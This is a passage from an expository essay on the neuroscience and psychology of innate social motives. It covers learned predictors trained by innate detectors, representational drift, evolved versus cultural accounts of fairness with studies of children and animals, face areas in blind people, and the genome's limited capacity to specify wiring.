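
Byrnes first answered that the cortex represents fewer things at once than the objector supposed. Attention moves perhaps ten times a second, and the orienting reflex keeps it mostly on the spider when the predictor updates. The objector then imagined someone alone in a basement when a spider lands on an old exercise bike. The person is now looking at the bike too, yet nobody would expect them to become afraid of exercise bikes.

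Byrnes conceded that his first reply did not cover this case and that the person does learn something about the bike. But he thought calling this a fear of bikes was misleading. The predictor has learned that this bike, bikes in general, this basement and this lighting are each weak evidence of danger. A different bike in a bright gym shares only one of these features, so the reaction may be too faint to notice. The same bike in the same basement and light would combine all four. Several safe encounters with other bikes would gradually erase the link between bikes and danger.

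The update rule supports this reply. Suppose the encounter gives "bike", "basement" and "dim light" a weight of 0.2 each. A bike in a gym then produces a forecast of 0.2, and a return to the basement produces 0.6. Byrnes also predicted that a real dread of bikes would develop if spiders jumped out of five different bikes in five different places. Under the rule, those five encounters would raise the weight of "bike" from 0.2 to 0.46.

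The rule also suggests an answer that Byrnes did not give. Most adults have met many spiders before they meet one on an exercise bike. If "spider" already has a weight of 0.89, recognising the spider almost fully predicts the reaction, and the bike's weight rises by only 0.2 × 0.11, or about 0.02. So the objection applies mainly to a person's first few encounters with spiders. A toddler's first spider should leave a broader fear than an adult's fiftieth, which researchers could test.

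### Following a concept that changes

The brain appears to routinely change how it represents a concept, which could detach a motive from that concept. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) describes evidence that connections between neurons turn over constantly, and that the neural activity behind a well-practised behaviour shifts while the behaviour remains stable.

A predictor that continues to learn can follow these shifts. Suppose two cortical neurons represent "spider", each with a weight of 0.5, so that together they forecast the full reaction. Over some months, one drops out and a new neuron with a weight of 0 takes its place. The forecast for the next spider is 0.5. But the innate detector still responds to the skittering shape, so the signal is still 1, and the difference of 0.5 adds 0.1 to each active neuron's weight. The forecast for the following spider is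 0.7. After two more spiders it reaches 0.89, with part of it now coming from the new neuron.

The detector makes this possible because it does not depend on the cortex. It responds to the same crude pattern in adulthood as in childhood, and every encounter with a real spider corrects the predictor. The correction works only if encounters are frequent compared with the rate of change. If both neurons dropped out before the next spider appeared, the word "spider" would have no effect until the predictor had relearned the connection.

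In *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts*, Byrnes suggests that imprinting in geese is an exception because the predictor's error signal stays at zero once the critical period ends. He thinks that if the predictor gradually stopped working, the goose might rely on another motive instead, such as a wish to stay near familiar geese.

The predictor may also have little to correct. Byrnes notes that adults can recall and understand memories from decades ago, which suggests that the representation of a concept stays fairly stable after early childhood. Alternatively, the cortex may change only in ways that leave existing connections working. Simulations of artificial networks have reproduced the observed drift both with outputs that track it and with learning that avoids disturbing the old outputs. Current methods of analysis cannot reliably tell the two apart.

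### Detecting other people

The same mechanism can begin with a detector for people. Byrnes claims that nearly all animals have innate detectors for members of their own species (conspecifics). In humans, these would respond to cues such as faces, gait, voices and touch. His main evidence is that animals behave differently towards their own species, for example when they mate, fight, huddle or care for their young, which requires some way of recognising them.

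Byrnes proposes that all these detectors trigger one innate response. Earlier versions of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* called it the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. In April 2026 he renamed it the "social attention reflex", because he now thinks of it as brief and involuntary, like a startle. A predictor learns to forecast the reflex just as another learns to forecast the reaction to spiders. Ana's reflex can therefore fire when she thinks about Marco, even if he is in another city. Since voices and touch also trigger the reflex, people born blind could develop the same predictor.

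This is enough for an innate circuit to detect that Ana is thinking about a person, but not to distinguish Marco from Piotr or praise from an insult. Those distinctions require further signals. Byrnes builds his accounts of compassion and the drive for approval on this first signal.

A young child's fear of strangers might show how a detector and a predictor work together in social life. Suppose that signs of a nearby adult trigger fear by default. If the child's predictors forecast comfort, as they would for a parent, the innate circuit follows the forecast and the child stays calm. A stranger prompts no such forecast, so the child is frightened. Byrnes offered this as practice in using the theory and did not insist that children work this way. A reader tentatively suggested that infants might instead learn to expect both good and bad things from any unfamiliar person, without an innate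 circuit for strangers, because people are much harder to predict than rocks or furniture.

The trigger for laughter, for example, becomes more abstract with age. In the *Asterisk* essay, Marblestone describes Byrnes's idea that innate circuits cause laughter when a situation shows mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as when a parent tickles a baby. A predictor learns which situations precede laughter. As the child's concepts develop, those situations come to include a teasing remark or an awkward silence, where the only danger is social.

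### How confident Byrnes is, and how to test the proposal

Byrnes is less confident about the later parts of his argument. He regards the innate detectors (including those for members of the same species), the predictors, and the division of the brain into two subsystems as "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about forced attention and variable learning rates, and about using them to explain how people register each other's feelings. He calls the circuits for particular social motives much more speculative, and oversimplified at best.

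These ratings apply much more to the functions than to the anatomy. Byrnes is unsure where the visual detectors are, and offers several candidate locations for the predictors. He thinks the teaching signal probably passes through the edge of the ventral tegmental area, a part of the brainstem with many dopamine neurons. Mice do have a suitable route. In *Neural circuit underlying individual differences in visual escape habituation*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2025) repeatedly showed mice a looming shadow and found two patterns of defensive behaviour. One involved a pathway from the superior colliculus through the ventral tegmental area to the amygdala, and the other involved a pathway through the thalamus. The first pathway helps to control escape and could also carry a teaching signal, but the experiment does not show that it trains a predictor.

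"Rock-solid" is also Byrnes's own judgement, and Marblestone is more cautious. He told Patel that the theory is "very speculative" and that it is hard to name the exact next experiment or turn the theory into a graduate student's project.

Byrnes suggests an experiment to find the cells behind the social attention reflex. Researchers would first identify an innate detector for members of the same species, such as a face detector in the brainstem, then trace its outgoing connections and study each group of cells they reach. Byrnes's first guess is the medial preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus whose many small groups of cells often take part in social behaviour. In mice, which rely heavily on smell, the tracing might have to start from an odour detector.

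In the theory, several detectors trigger the same reflex, so the right cells in each group should respond to a conspecific's voice or touch as well as to its face. After learning, they should also respond to a cue that merely reminds the animal of a companion. Cells that responded to faces alone would be part of a detector, or of some narrower reaction. If every candidate were like that, Byrnes would have to give up the idea of a single signal for thinking about others, though separate predictors could still learn from each detector.

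## Evolved modules and cultural learning, with fairness as the test case

Turner, Cannell and Byrnes all assume that people have to learn what a cheat is. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby instead argue that natural selection built specialised mechanisms for problems that human ancestors faced repeatedly, and that these mechanisms contain concepts of their own. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues nearly the opposite, that genes supply a few small biases and culture builds the specialised mechanisms. Fairness is a useful test of both views because researchers have studied it in several societies, in young children and in other animals.

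### Mechanisms that come with their own concepts

Cosmides and Tooby's best-known example is a detector of cheats. Trading favours benefits both people, but only if each can avoid partners who take and never give back. Selection should therefore have favoured people who could recognise such partners. Cosmides and Tooby propose a mechanism that represents an exchange as a benefit and a requirement that someone must meet to be entitled to it, and a cheat as someone who takes the benefit without meeting the requirement. Children learn which benefits and requirements matter where they live, but the basic categories develop without teaching.

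Their main evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, but most people overlook the 7. In another version, the rule is that anyone drinking beer in a bar must be over 18, and the cards represent a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. Most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Cosmides also reversed some rules of exchange so that logic called for different cards. Most people still picked whoever had taken the benefit and whoever had not met the requirement, as if looking for cheats.

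The anthropologist Dan Sperber agrees that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms but doubts this evidence. He and his colleagues argued that the wording of the bar problem draws attention to the right cards, so the result doesn't require a special detector. The volunteers were also adults, who had had years to learn about cheats.

Sperber contributed the distinction between the inputs a mechanism evolved to handle and all the inputs that trigger it. A mechanism for recognising faces also responds to masks, and a cheat detector might respond to a vending machine that keeps a customer's money.

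If genes build the concept of a cheat, they can also connect it to anger, because both would be in predictable places. This avoids Turner's problem for the concept but not for the information the cheat detector needs. Someone whose colleague takes the credit for their report has to recognise credit as a benefit, and nobody is born with a concept of professional credit. Learned predictors like those Byrnes describes could help by forecasting which things are rewarding, so the two theories are partly compatible.

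The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed a looser version in 2006. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2024) treats it as the standard account of how people handle social rules. In their model, one innate mechanism notices signs of a rule and works out what the rule is. Another stores the rule and makes the person want to follow it and punish anyone who breaks it. The rules come from the surrounding society and might concern marriage between cousins or who may wear a particular hat. Genes would have to specify only where the brain stores rules, not their content.

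### How culture could build the mechanism

Heyes introduced the term "cognitive gadget" for a specialised mental mechanism that children assemble through social interaction, an idea she set out in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). Reading shows that such mechanisms are possible, because writing is too recent for a genetically inherited mechanism for reading to have evolved. Gadgets can also improve through culture over time, because groups whose way of thinking helps them cooperate pass it on to more people.

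*Rethinking Norm Psychology* proposes that genes provide a "starter kit" that makes children better at learning from others about everything, including fairness. The kit includes better learning and memory, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and more sensitivity to social rewards than our primate ancestors had.

A toddler who hands over a toy gets a hug, and so hands over toys more often. Some behaviour then becomes rewarding in itself, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. Heyes's example is a Victorian child who learns to stand up whenever an adult enters the room, because adults respond with smiles and attention. The feeling of standing up precedes those rewards so often that it becomes pleasant, and the child no longer needs the smiles.

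In middle childhood, children increasingly think about what other people expect of them. Adults and other children talk about what is allowed, and a child uses this talk to interpret their own feelings. Unease after refusing to share becomes guilt, and discomfort at someone else's refusal becomes indignation. Culture therefore supplies the concept of unfairness and shapes the emotion that goes with it.

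The early part of this account relies on the same kind of learning as shard theory and likewise doesn't explain why a smile or a hug is rewarding to begin with. Heyes attributes that reward value to the starter kit's sensitivity to social rewards. Even the cultural account therefore requires some innate social rewards, though not one for fairness.

Critics object that a useful gadget would not have remained purely cultural. If every child had to learn how to think about fairness, selection should have favoured genes that reduced the learning needed, until the mechanism was largely innate. Heyes replies that this is possible, but the best evidence is against it. Many psychologists believed that people have a special mechanism for learning to fear snakes. Snakes do attract attention more readily than flowers, but fear of them fades at the same rate as a learned fear of flowers and responds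 just as well to instructions. Selection seems to have changed what people notice without changing how they learn. This evidence also fits Byrnes's proposal that innate detectors direct attention while learning follows a general rule.

### What each view predicts

| | Evolved module | Cultural gadget |
|---|---|---|
| Age of onset | Early, or on a fixed schedule, without much opportunity to learn | Simple sharing and protest early; reasoning about rules later, and sooner where people discuss rules more |
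| Variation between societies | The same basic mechanism everywhere, possibly with different local rules | Differences in how people think about fairness as well as in their rules |
| Other animals | Present in species that faced a similar problem, or only in humans if the mechanism evolved recently | General learning, frustration and aggression, without a concept of fairness |

These predictions are weaker tests than they seem, because an evolved mechanism can mature late, as adult teeth do, and societies facing similar problems can independently arrive at similar rules. Heyes therefore proposes a stricter test, adapted from Noam Chomsky's argument about language. If children show an ability before their surroundings have given them enough information to learn it, genes probably supplied what was missing. Early onset doesn't count as evidence of innateness if the information was available.

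### Children who refuse unequal shares

*The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015) tested 866 pairs of children in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The two children sat facing each other while an experimenter set out small food treats for both. One child, aged 4 to 15, could accept or reject the division. If that child rejected it, neither got anything.

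In 429 pairs, the unequal divisions gave the deciding child one treat and the partner four, and in the other 437 they gave the deciding child four and the partner one. Each pair also saw equal divisions, with one treat for each child. The researchers measured aversion to inequality by how much more often children rejected unequal divisions than equal ones.

Children in all seven societies came to reject getting less than their partner. They did so by the age of 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, but only by about 10 in the Mexican village. Only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda also came to reject getting more, and they did so several years later.

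Blake and colleagues concluded that culture influences children's refusal of a larger share more strongly than their refusal of a smaller one. In Uganda, they recruited children from schools that had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who might have encouraged Western norms of equality. They also considered that children might refuse a larger share to protect their reputation, or might learn norms of equality in societies where strangers often trade. The study included no foraging or herding societies, and children who accepted the larger share might still reject it as adults.

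The evidence does not establish that the dislike of getting less is innate and the dislike of getting more is cultural. The dislike of getting less appears several years later in some societies than in others, which a mechanism that matures on a fixed schedule would not easily explain. Children could also learn it in every society, since they all have reasons to dislike losing out to a rival. And refusing to get less may have little to do with fairness. A child who gives up one treat to stop a partner from getting four could be acting out of spite or protecting their own standing. Blake and colleagues noted that many of the Mexican children played with someone they already knew, in a close-knit Maya village where there may be less rivalry.

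Disappointment may be a simpler explanation for why a child would refuse one treat when the partner was getting four. Four treats were on the table only when the division was unequal, so the child might have been disappointed at missing the larger pile, regardless of who got it. Other experiments with children and adults have controlled for this and still found that the other person's share matters. Refusing four treats when the partner is getting one is a clearer sign of a concern for fairness, because disappointment could not explain it. This refusal also varies more between societies.

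This variation is evidence against a uniform preference for equal shares, but it is consistent with both Heyes's account and Sripada and Stich's, since both expect children to learn local rules. Heyes cites a different experiment as evidence against Sripada and Stich's model. Researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group commonly listened to a certain kind of music. The children then disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some explained that it was not allowed. If people had a dedicated mechanism for storing rules about right and wrong, being told what is common should not have such a strong effect.

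Children's responses to another person's reputation also differ between cultures. At age 3 in China, but only at age 5 in Germany, children preferentially helped people they had seen help others. Heyes takes this as a sign of cultural learning, although the comparison doesn't identify which experiences caused the difference.

### Infants and helpers

Evidence from infants would be more persuasive because they have had little time to learn. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom (2007) had infants watch a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed the climber up, and another pushed it down. When an experimenter offered the infants both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Many researchers took this as evidence that people begin to judge others' conduct long before anyone explains right and wrong to them.

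A much larger replication failed to find the preference. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories and analyzed data from 567. When the characters helped or hindered a climber, 49.34% of infants chose the helper. When the characters pushed an inanimate object instead, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other. If about half of the 567 infants were in each condition, chance would typically move these percentages by up to six points, so a preference nearly as strong as the original would have been obvious.

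Hamlin and her co-authors on the replication concluded that the preference in the hill task is weaker than earlier studies had suggested, develops later, or is absent. Infants may still show it in other tasks, but the result removes what was probably the best-known evidence that moral judgement begins in the first year. Heyes had argued that infants could come to prefer the helper through general associative learning, but in the hill task there may be no preference to explain.

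Toddlers do react in other experiments, in which an adult moves an object in a particular way and a puppet then moves it differently. Some children between 18 months and 3 years say "No!" or put the object back where the adult had placed it. This could show an innate readiness to enforce rules, but the children have seen the action only once, from one person, with no sign that it is a rule. Heyes thinks they dislike unexpected events and have learned that words such as "stop" change what other people do.

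She suggests testing this by rewarding some children, before the experiment, for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If general learning explains the protests, these children should object when the puppet copies the adult and stay calm when it doesn't. If an innate rule mechanism is responsible, the rewards should make little difference.

### Unequal pay in monkeys

If monkeys also objected to unfair treatment, human culture could not be the whole explanation. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal (2003) trained five female capuchin monkeys to exchange a token for food. The monkeys were more likely to refuse cucumber or keep the token when a neighbour got a grape for the same exchange than when the neighbour also got cucumber, and some threw the cucumber at the experimenter.

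The monkeys might have been comparing their reward with their neighbour's, or just seeing a grape might have made cucumber less appealing. Many later experiments tried to separate these explanations by placing the better food in an empty cage, or by holding it up before giving both animals the ordinary food.

*No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) combined the original data from 23 studies of this kind, covering 302 animals from 18 species and 60,430 observations. The table converts its main estimates into odds, the chance of a refusal divided by the chance of an acceptance.

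| Comparison | Studies and animals | Odds of refusal multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner gets a better deal, against all other trials | 23 studies, 302 animals | 1.29 | 0.97–1.72 |
| Better food is on show, whoever gets it, against none on show | 23 studies, 302 animals | 1.67 | 1.11–2.60 |
| Partner gets a better deal, against better food merely on show | 17 studies, 244 animals | 1.00 | 0.68–1.41 |

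An animal that normally refuses 10% of offers would refuse about 13% when its partner got a better deal, which was not a statistically significant increase, and about 16% when better food was on show. In the last row, which is the direct test of fairness, the partner's treatment made no measurable difference. Ritov and colleagues concluded that disappointment fits the refusals better than a dislike of inequality does.

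The combined result does not rule out an effect in a particular species. The capuchin data came from only 43 monkeys. A better deal for the partner multiplied their odds of refusal by 1.45, but the interval, from 0.75 to 2.66, is compatible with no effect or a substantial one. Seven of the 30 eligible studies are missing because their data were unavailable, but only one of the seven had reported a dislike of inequality. The analysis also excluded studies of dogs, which measured behaviour differently and have often reported an effect.

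Brosnan contributed data to the analysis and commented on an earlier version. Before it appeared, Brosnan (2023) had argued in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice* that some other species respond badly when a social partner gets a better outcome. Defenders of that view say the reaction depends on details such as how hungry the animals are and whether they sit side by side. Ritov and colleagues answer that hunger should affect disappointment too, and disappointment still showed up. Brosnan and colleagues have since studied capuchins and chimpanzees in groups, which the analysis did not cover. In their 2026 study, the chimpanzees' responses to getting less depended on food quality and on their relationships with the others present.

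Bonobos may be an exception. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, found that bonobos refused to take part more often when a partner got better food. In a second experiment, the researchers compared food from a human with food from a machine, because an animal might be disappointed in a person who could have treated it better, but probably not in a machine. Disappointment with the human did not explain the refusals, but this experiment's results only partly fitted a dislike of inequality.

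Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann (2025), in *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups*, propose that our ancestors first expected particular partners to treat them in certain ways, and that these expectations evolved into a more general sense of fairness. If so, an animal could resent poor treatment from a companion without comparing its share with anyone else's.

Disappointment is also a possible answer to Turner's question about cheats. It could be the crude cue that Cannell's account lacked for training a response to injustice. Many animals seem to react when they get less than the best food in sight, and an innate circuit could detect that shortfall without any concept of fairness. A child's learned predictors could then come to predict the same reaction when the child thinks of a sibling getting the larger slice. This would explain anger at getting less, but not why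 some children turn down the larger share.

### The wish to punish

In laboratory games, adults and children from about the age of 6 give up some of their winnings to punish a player who treated someone else unfairly. Adults do so even when they believe the offender will never find out, so they can't be trying to teach the offender a lesson. Sripada and Stich saw this willingness to give up winnings to punish others as evidence of an innate mechanism for enforcing rules.

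Heyes accepts that people find punishment rewarding in itself, but doubts that the reward is specific to enforcing rules or to humans. Studies of everyday life find that people seldom make sacrifices to punish strangers on someone else's behalf. In small-scale societies, they rarely do so unless the offender has seriously harmed them or their relatives. People who punish in laboratory games may partly be trying to impress the researchers. Dominant chimpanzees punish others who steal their food, and rats, mice and hamsters will work for a chance to fight. If aggression was already rewarding in our distant ancestors, people need only learn whom to be angry with, and evolution did not have to create a new reward for justice.

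This works best when the victim and the punisher are the same individual. In *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022) notes little evidence that great apes punish others on behalf of a third party. Gonzalez-Cabrera argues that human norms developed from two abilities that shaped each other's evolution: the reasoning about means and ends that people share with other apes, and the human ability to pursue goals jointly. That might explain how people represent a rule as belonging to the whole group. Explaining anger at an injustice to a stranger also requires some way for the stranger's loss to affect the observer's innate circuits.

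### Factual questions that divide the theories

The theories described so far disagree on several questions that evidence could settle:

- How much of its content does the cortex learn? Turner and Byrnes think it learns nearly all of it, whereas Cosmides and Tooby expect some social concepts to develop under the control of genes.
- Can a learned concept set off an innate reaction by itself, as Byrnes and Cannell think, or does reward only strengthen the thoughts that led to it, as in shard theory?
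- Which social rewards are innate? Heyes needs only a general sensitivity to other people's responses, while Byrnes adds the wish for admiration.
- What information reaches the innate circuits? A detector of cheats would need information about benefits and requirements, which is more than the crude sensory cues and bodily signals that Byrnes and Kulveit start from.
- Does the connection between a motive and a concept form in infancy, as Cannell proposes, or keep changing throughout life, as in most of Byrnes's examples?
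- How far can upbringing redirect a motive? Heyes's account implies that consistent rewards could teach children to protest against almost any departure from a familiar pattern. Sripada and Stich also expect the rules to vary, but they expect the desire to follow and enforce them to develop everywhere. Cosmides and Tooby expect a sensitivity to cheats to persist under very different upbringings.
- Do other animals compare their own rewards with those of their companions? If they do, part of the human response to unfairness is older than human culture. If they don't, the comparison could be a recent genetic adaptation or something that children learn.

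## Whether fixed wiring could read the cortex

The simplest way for genes to attach reward to a learned concept would be to reward activity at one spot in the cortex. Sutskever suggested this to Patel as a speculation. Cortical neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, so neurons that work on the same thing, such as speech, have to sit together in a region. These regions lie in much the same place in most people. Evolution could therefore have made activity at a fixed set of coordinates rewarding, without any gene that specifies what the neurons there represent.

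Sutskever then rejected the idea, because children who lose half their brain still develop the usual regions, all in the remaining half. Patel objected that in people born blind, another sense takes over the visual parts of the cortex, yet they presumably still want others to like them. Both objections concern whole regions. A fixed connection would also have to work at a much finer scale, because a region holds millions of neurons and represents many things.

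### Smell has no map

The best evidence against fixed addresses comes from the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell. Receptor cells in the nose send fibres to predictable points in the olfactory bulb, a structure at the front of the brain. Fibres from the bulb then spread across the piriform cortex in no apparent order. Dan Stettler and Richard Axel reported in 2009 that each odour activates its own scattered set of piriform neurons. A later imaging study, *Odor identity coding by distributed ensembles of neurons in the mouse olfactory cortex*, confirmed that neurons selective for an odour do not cluster. It also found that an odour could be identified about equally well from several patches of the cortex.

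The scattered sets of neurons that respond to each odour also change over weeks. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) used implanted probes to record the same neurons in mice for weeks. Every eighth day, the mice smelled four or eight neutral odours, seven times each. Of the 379 neurons followed for 32 days, only 2.8% kept stable responses. Responses on one day explained 94% of the variation in responses that same day, but only 52% eight days later and 8% after 32 days. A simple classifier trained to identify odours from the first day's activity performed close to chance by the end.

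A genetically specified connection to a few piriform neurons would therefore signal one odour this month and a different one the next. But the mice that had received a foot shock with one odour kept retreating from that odour throughout the experiment, even though its representation drifted about as fast as those of neutral odours. Whatever brain circuit produced the retreat either kept adjusting to the changing code or did not use it.

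The first possibility would fit Byrnes's learned predictors, which can follow a drifting concept as long as the teaching signal keeps arriving. But the second is just as plausible. The olfactory bulb also sends signals directly to part of the amygdala, and the bulb's code is much steadier. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that odour responses there stayed relatively stable over six months. The mice may therefore have learned to fear a pattern of activity in the bulb.

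Frequent use slows the drift. Schoonover and colleagues measured it as an angle, with 0° for an identical pattern of activity and 90° for an unrelated one. Odours that the mice smelled every day drifted by 0.4° a day, against 0.9° for unfamiliar ones. When the daily exposure stopped, the drift returned to about 1° a day. If social concepts behave the same way, the representation of a close friend should drift more slowly than that of a schoolmate nobody has mentioned in years.

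It is unclear how much of the cortex resembles the piriform. The visual cortex receives orderly input from the eyes, and Schoonover and colleagues note that its response to basic features varies from day to day around a fixed average. They suspect that orderly input limits drift, and that higher areas, which may lack it, drift more. Research summarised in *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) partly supports them. In the visual cortex of mice, responses to moving stripes were stable for weeks, while responses to natural films changed considerably. A thought about a friend's opinion is probably more like the films than the stripes, but nobody has tracked the neurons for such a thought over months.

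Even the piriform cortex may be wired less randomly than textbooks describe. A reviewer of *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* objected to the paper's assumption of random connections and cited several recent studies that found structure in the wiring from the olfactory bulb to the piriform and within the piriform.

### How two random codes can agree

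People agree that a lemon smells more like a lime than like coffee, even though different neurons respond to lemon in each person. Critics of the random model thought this agreement counted against it. As the Simons Foundation (2020) reported, they argued that random connections would give lemon and lime unrelated patterns of activity, so nothing a person learned about one would carry over to the other.

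Schaffer, Stettler and colleagues (2018) answered this with a mathematical model in *Odor Perception on the Two Sides of the Brain*. Lemon and lime activate overlapping sets of points in the olfactory bulb. Random connections reduce this overlap but don't remove it, so some of the same piriform neurons respond to both. Suppose a circuit in Ana's brain and one in Marco's both learn to respond to lemon, each by strengthening its connections from a different set of neurons. Lime activates part of each set, so both circuits respond to lime too.

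The Zuckerman Institute's *A Rose is a Rose is a Rose* (2018) reports an earlier estimate that the brain needs only about 50,000 of its roughly one million piriform neurons to tell odours apart. In the model, two brains may need all of their piriform neurons to judge new odours consistently. They also need some shared experience, though a small amount is enough.

In the model, two brains can attach the same reaction to the same things using entirely different neurons, provided that each receives similar training. This removes one reason for wanting a concept to have a fixed location in the cortex. But a fixed connection involves no training, so it would still need the concept to be in the same place in every brain.

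Experience also seems to coordinate codes within a single brain. *Bilateral Alignment of Receptive Fields in the Olfactory Cortex* describes experiments in which researchers delivered odours to one nostril of a mouse at a time. Individual neurons responded similarly to an odour from either side, and a decoder fitted to responses from one nostril worked well for the other. Purely random connections could not produce this match. Hebbian learning, in which neurons that are active together strengthen their connections, readily explains it, since both nostrils usually receive the same odours at the same time.

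### Faces have a usual place

The visual cortex is far more regular. Most people have a patch on the underside of the brain, the fusiform face area, that responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. Patches for places, bodies and written words lie nearby in a typical order.

This layout doesn't depend on sight. *Visual category selectivity is innate* (Bownds, 2017) describes an experiment in which van den Hurk and colleagues played sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects to 14 people born blind. Each category of sound produced a different pattern in the part of the cortex that handles visual categories in sighted people. After lining up the brains by their anatomy, the researchers could use the blind participants' patterns to predict which category a sighted person was looking at. The result also held for the subset of blind participants born without eyes.

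Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020), in *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, scanned 15 sighted people and 15 people born blind (numbers from Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain*) while they felt 3D-printed models of faces and other objects. Touching the faces activated the fusiform region in both groups. The senior author, Nancy Kanwisher, told MIT News that the patch formed "in the same location, with the same selectivity for faces". Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, used a device that turns simple drawings into sounds. After blind participants learned to distinguish faces from houses by ear, the sounds that encoded faces preferentially activated the left fusiform face area.

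These experiments weaken an argument that Turner and Patel both used. Turner thought that a blind person's concept of a person must lie in a radically different place from a sighted person's, so a circuit checking the usual place would miss it. For faces, at least, the location is roughly the same.

But "innate", the word in Bownds's title, is stronger than the experiments justify. The participants were blind, but they had spent years hearing voices and could feel their own faces. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that macaques raised without seeing any faces never developed normal face areas. Studying young infants controls for experience better than studying blind people. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months of age* describes category information in the same general region, which simple visual features did not explain. By two months, though,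 infants have had time to see many faces.

Reading is Heyes's example of a skill too recent to be innate, yet the area for written words forms in nearly the same part of the left hemisphere in most readers, whatever their language. Liu, Granovetter and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-sectional and longitudinal changes in category-selectivity in visual cortex following pediatric cortical resection*, cite scans of 54 right-handed students in which word-selective responses appeared only on the left in 47, on both sides in 5, and only on the right in none. A likely reason is that the area needs connections to the language regions, which are usually on the left. Ratan Murty and colleagues suggest that long-range connections similarly help determine where the face area forms. Genes can therefore make a concept's location predictable without containing any information about the concept.

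### After the removal of a hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. According to the National Eye Institute's *Word and face recognition can be adequately supported with half a brain* (2022), people who had this surgery were more than 80% accurate at telling whether two words or two faces differed. Liu and colleagues, several of whom worked on that earlier study, report average accuracies of 85% for 39 patients and 92% for controls.

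Their own study mapped 17 regions in a few patients who had lost varying amounts of visual cortex in childhood. In all three patients with removals on the left, the right hemisphere had a word area and the word-selective frontal and temporal regions that are normally on the left. In one girl, these frontal and temporal regions appeared on the right only in scans taken after the operation, at ages 13 and 15. Her right word area was also less selective for words than a typical left one, but the other two patients' word areas were normally selective. A patient with a removal on the right had the full set of visual regions on the left, in the usual order.

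Sutskever treated this kind of reorganisation as decisive. It rules out a reward circuit that checks one spot in one hemisphere and has no substitute, but it is weaker evidence against a pair of circuits, one on each side. The face area normally exists in both hemispheres, so a patient who loses the one on the right may still have the one on the left, where a second circuit could find it. The surgery also leaves the brainstem in place, and with it many of the innate circuits. The fixed-location idea makes a prediction about whether the patients care about approval as much as other people do, but the scans and tests covered only words, faces and objects.

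### Translating one brain's code into another's

Aligning two people's brains by anatomy matches up their face areas, but not the finer patterns inside them. In 2011 the neuroscientist James Haxby and colleagues introduced hyperalignment, a method for matching these patterns. They scanned people who watched the same film. At each moment, a person's brain activity is a list of numbers, one for each small spot in the scan. Hyperalignment looks for a rotation or reflection that turns one person's lists into the other's as closely as possible. If *X* and *Y* are tables of the two people's activity, with a row for each moment and a column for each spot, this is the rotation or reflection matrix *R* that makes *XR* closest to *Y*.

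Suppose each scan measures only two spots. A face gives (1, 0) in Ana and (0, 1) in Marco, and a house gives the reverse. Translating Ana's scans into Marco's means swapping the two numbers. If a mask gives (0.8, 0.2) in Ana, we can predict (0.2, 0.8) in Marco without showing him the mask.

The method works to the extent that things that are similar in one brain are similar in the other. This is only partly true in the piriform cortex. Schoonover and colleagues cite evidence that the relations between very similar odours are the same across individual mice, but they found that the relations between dissimilar odours drifted along with everything else.

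Hyperalignment shows that brains can share a fine-grained code that can't be read from fixed locations in the cortex. But aligning two brains requires knowing which moments of activity correspond, so both people must have experienced the same material. Genes contain no recording of how Ana's cortex responded to a face. The closest substitute they can provide is an innate detector that marks such moments as they happen, and the detector serves this purpose in both Cannell's and Byrnes's proposals.

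### How much wiring the genome can store

The genome is too small to specify every connection in the cortex. If genes did specify them all, they would avoid the translation problem, because they would determine where each concept was. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections among 10¹¹ neurons. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing where every connection ends would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is more than 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, most of which has other uses.

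The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The genome cannot list every connection, so it has to encode compact rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which. These rules can produce a great deal of useful structure, so an animal could still be born with much of its wiring in place.

The genome has ample room to store the wiring of a small innate detector, such as a circuit that responds to a face-like arrangement of blobs. Suppose the circuit has 1,000 neurons, each with 100 connections to others in the circuit. Each connection has 1,000 possible targets, so specifying it takes about 10 bits. The whole list then takes about a million bits, or about one six-thousandth of the genome. Wiring rules would take even less space than a full list.

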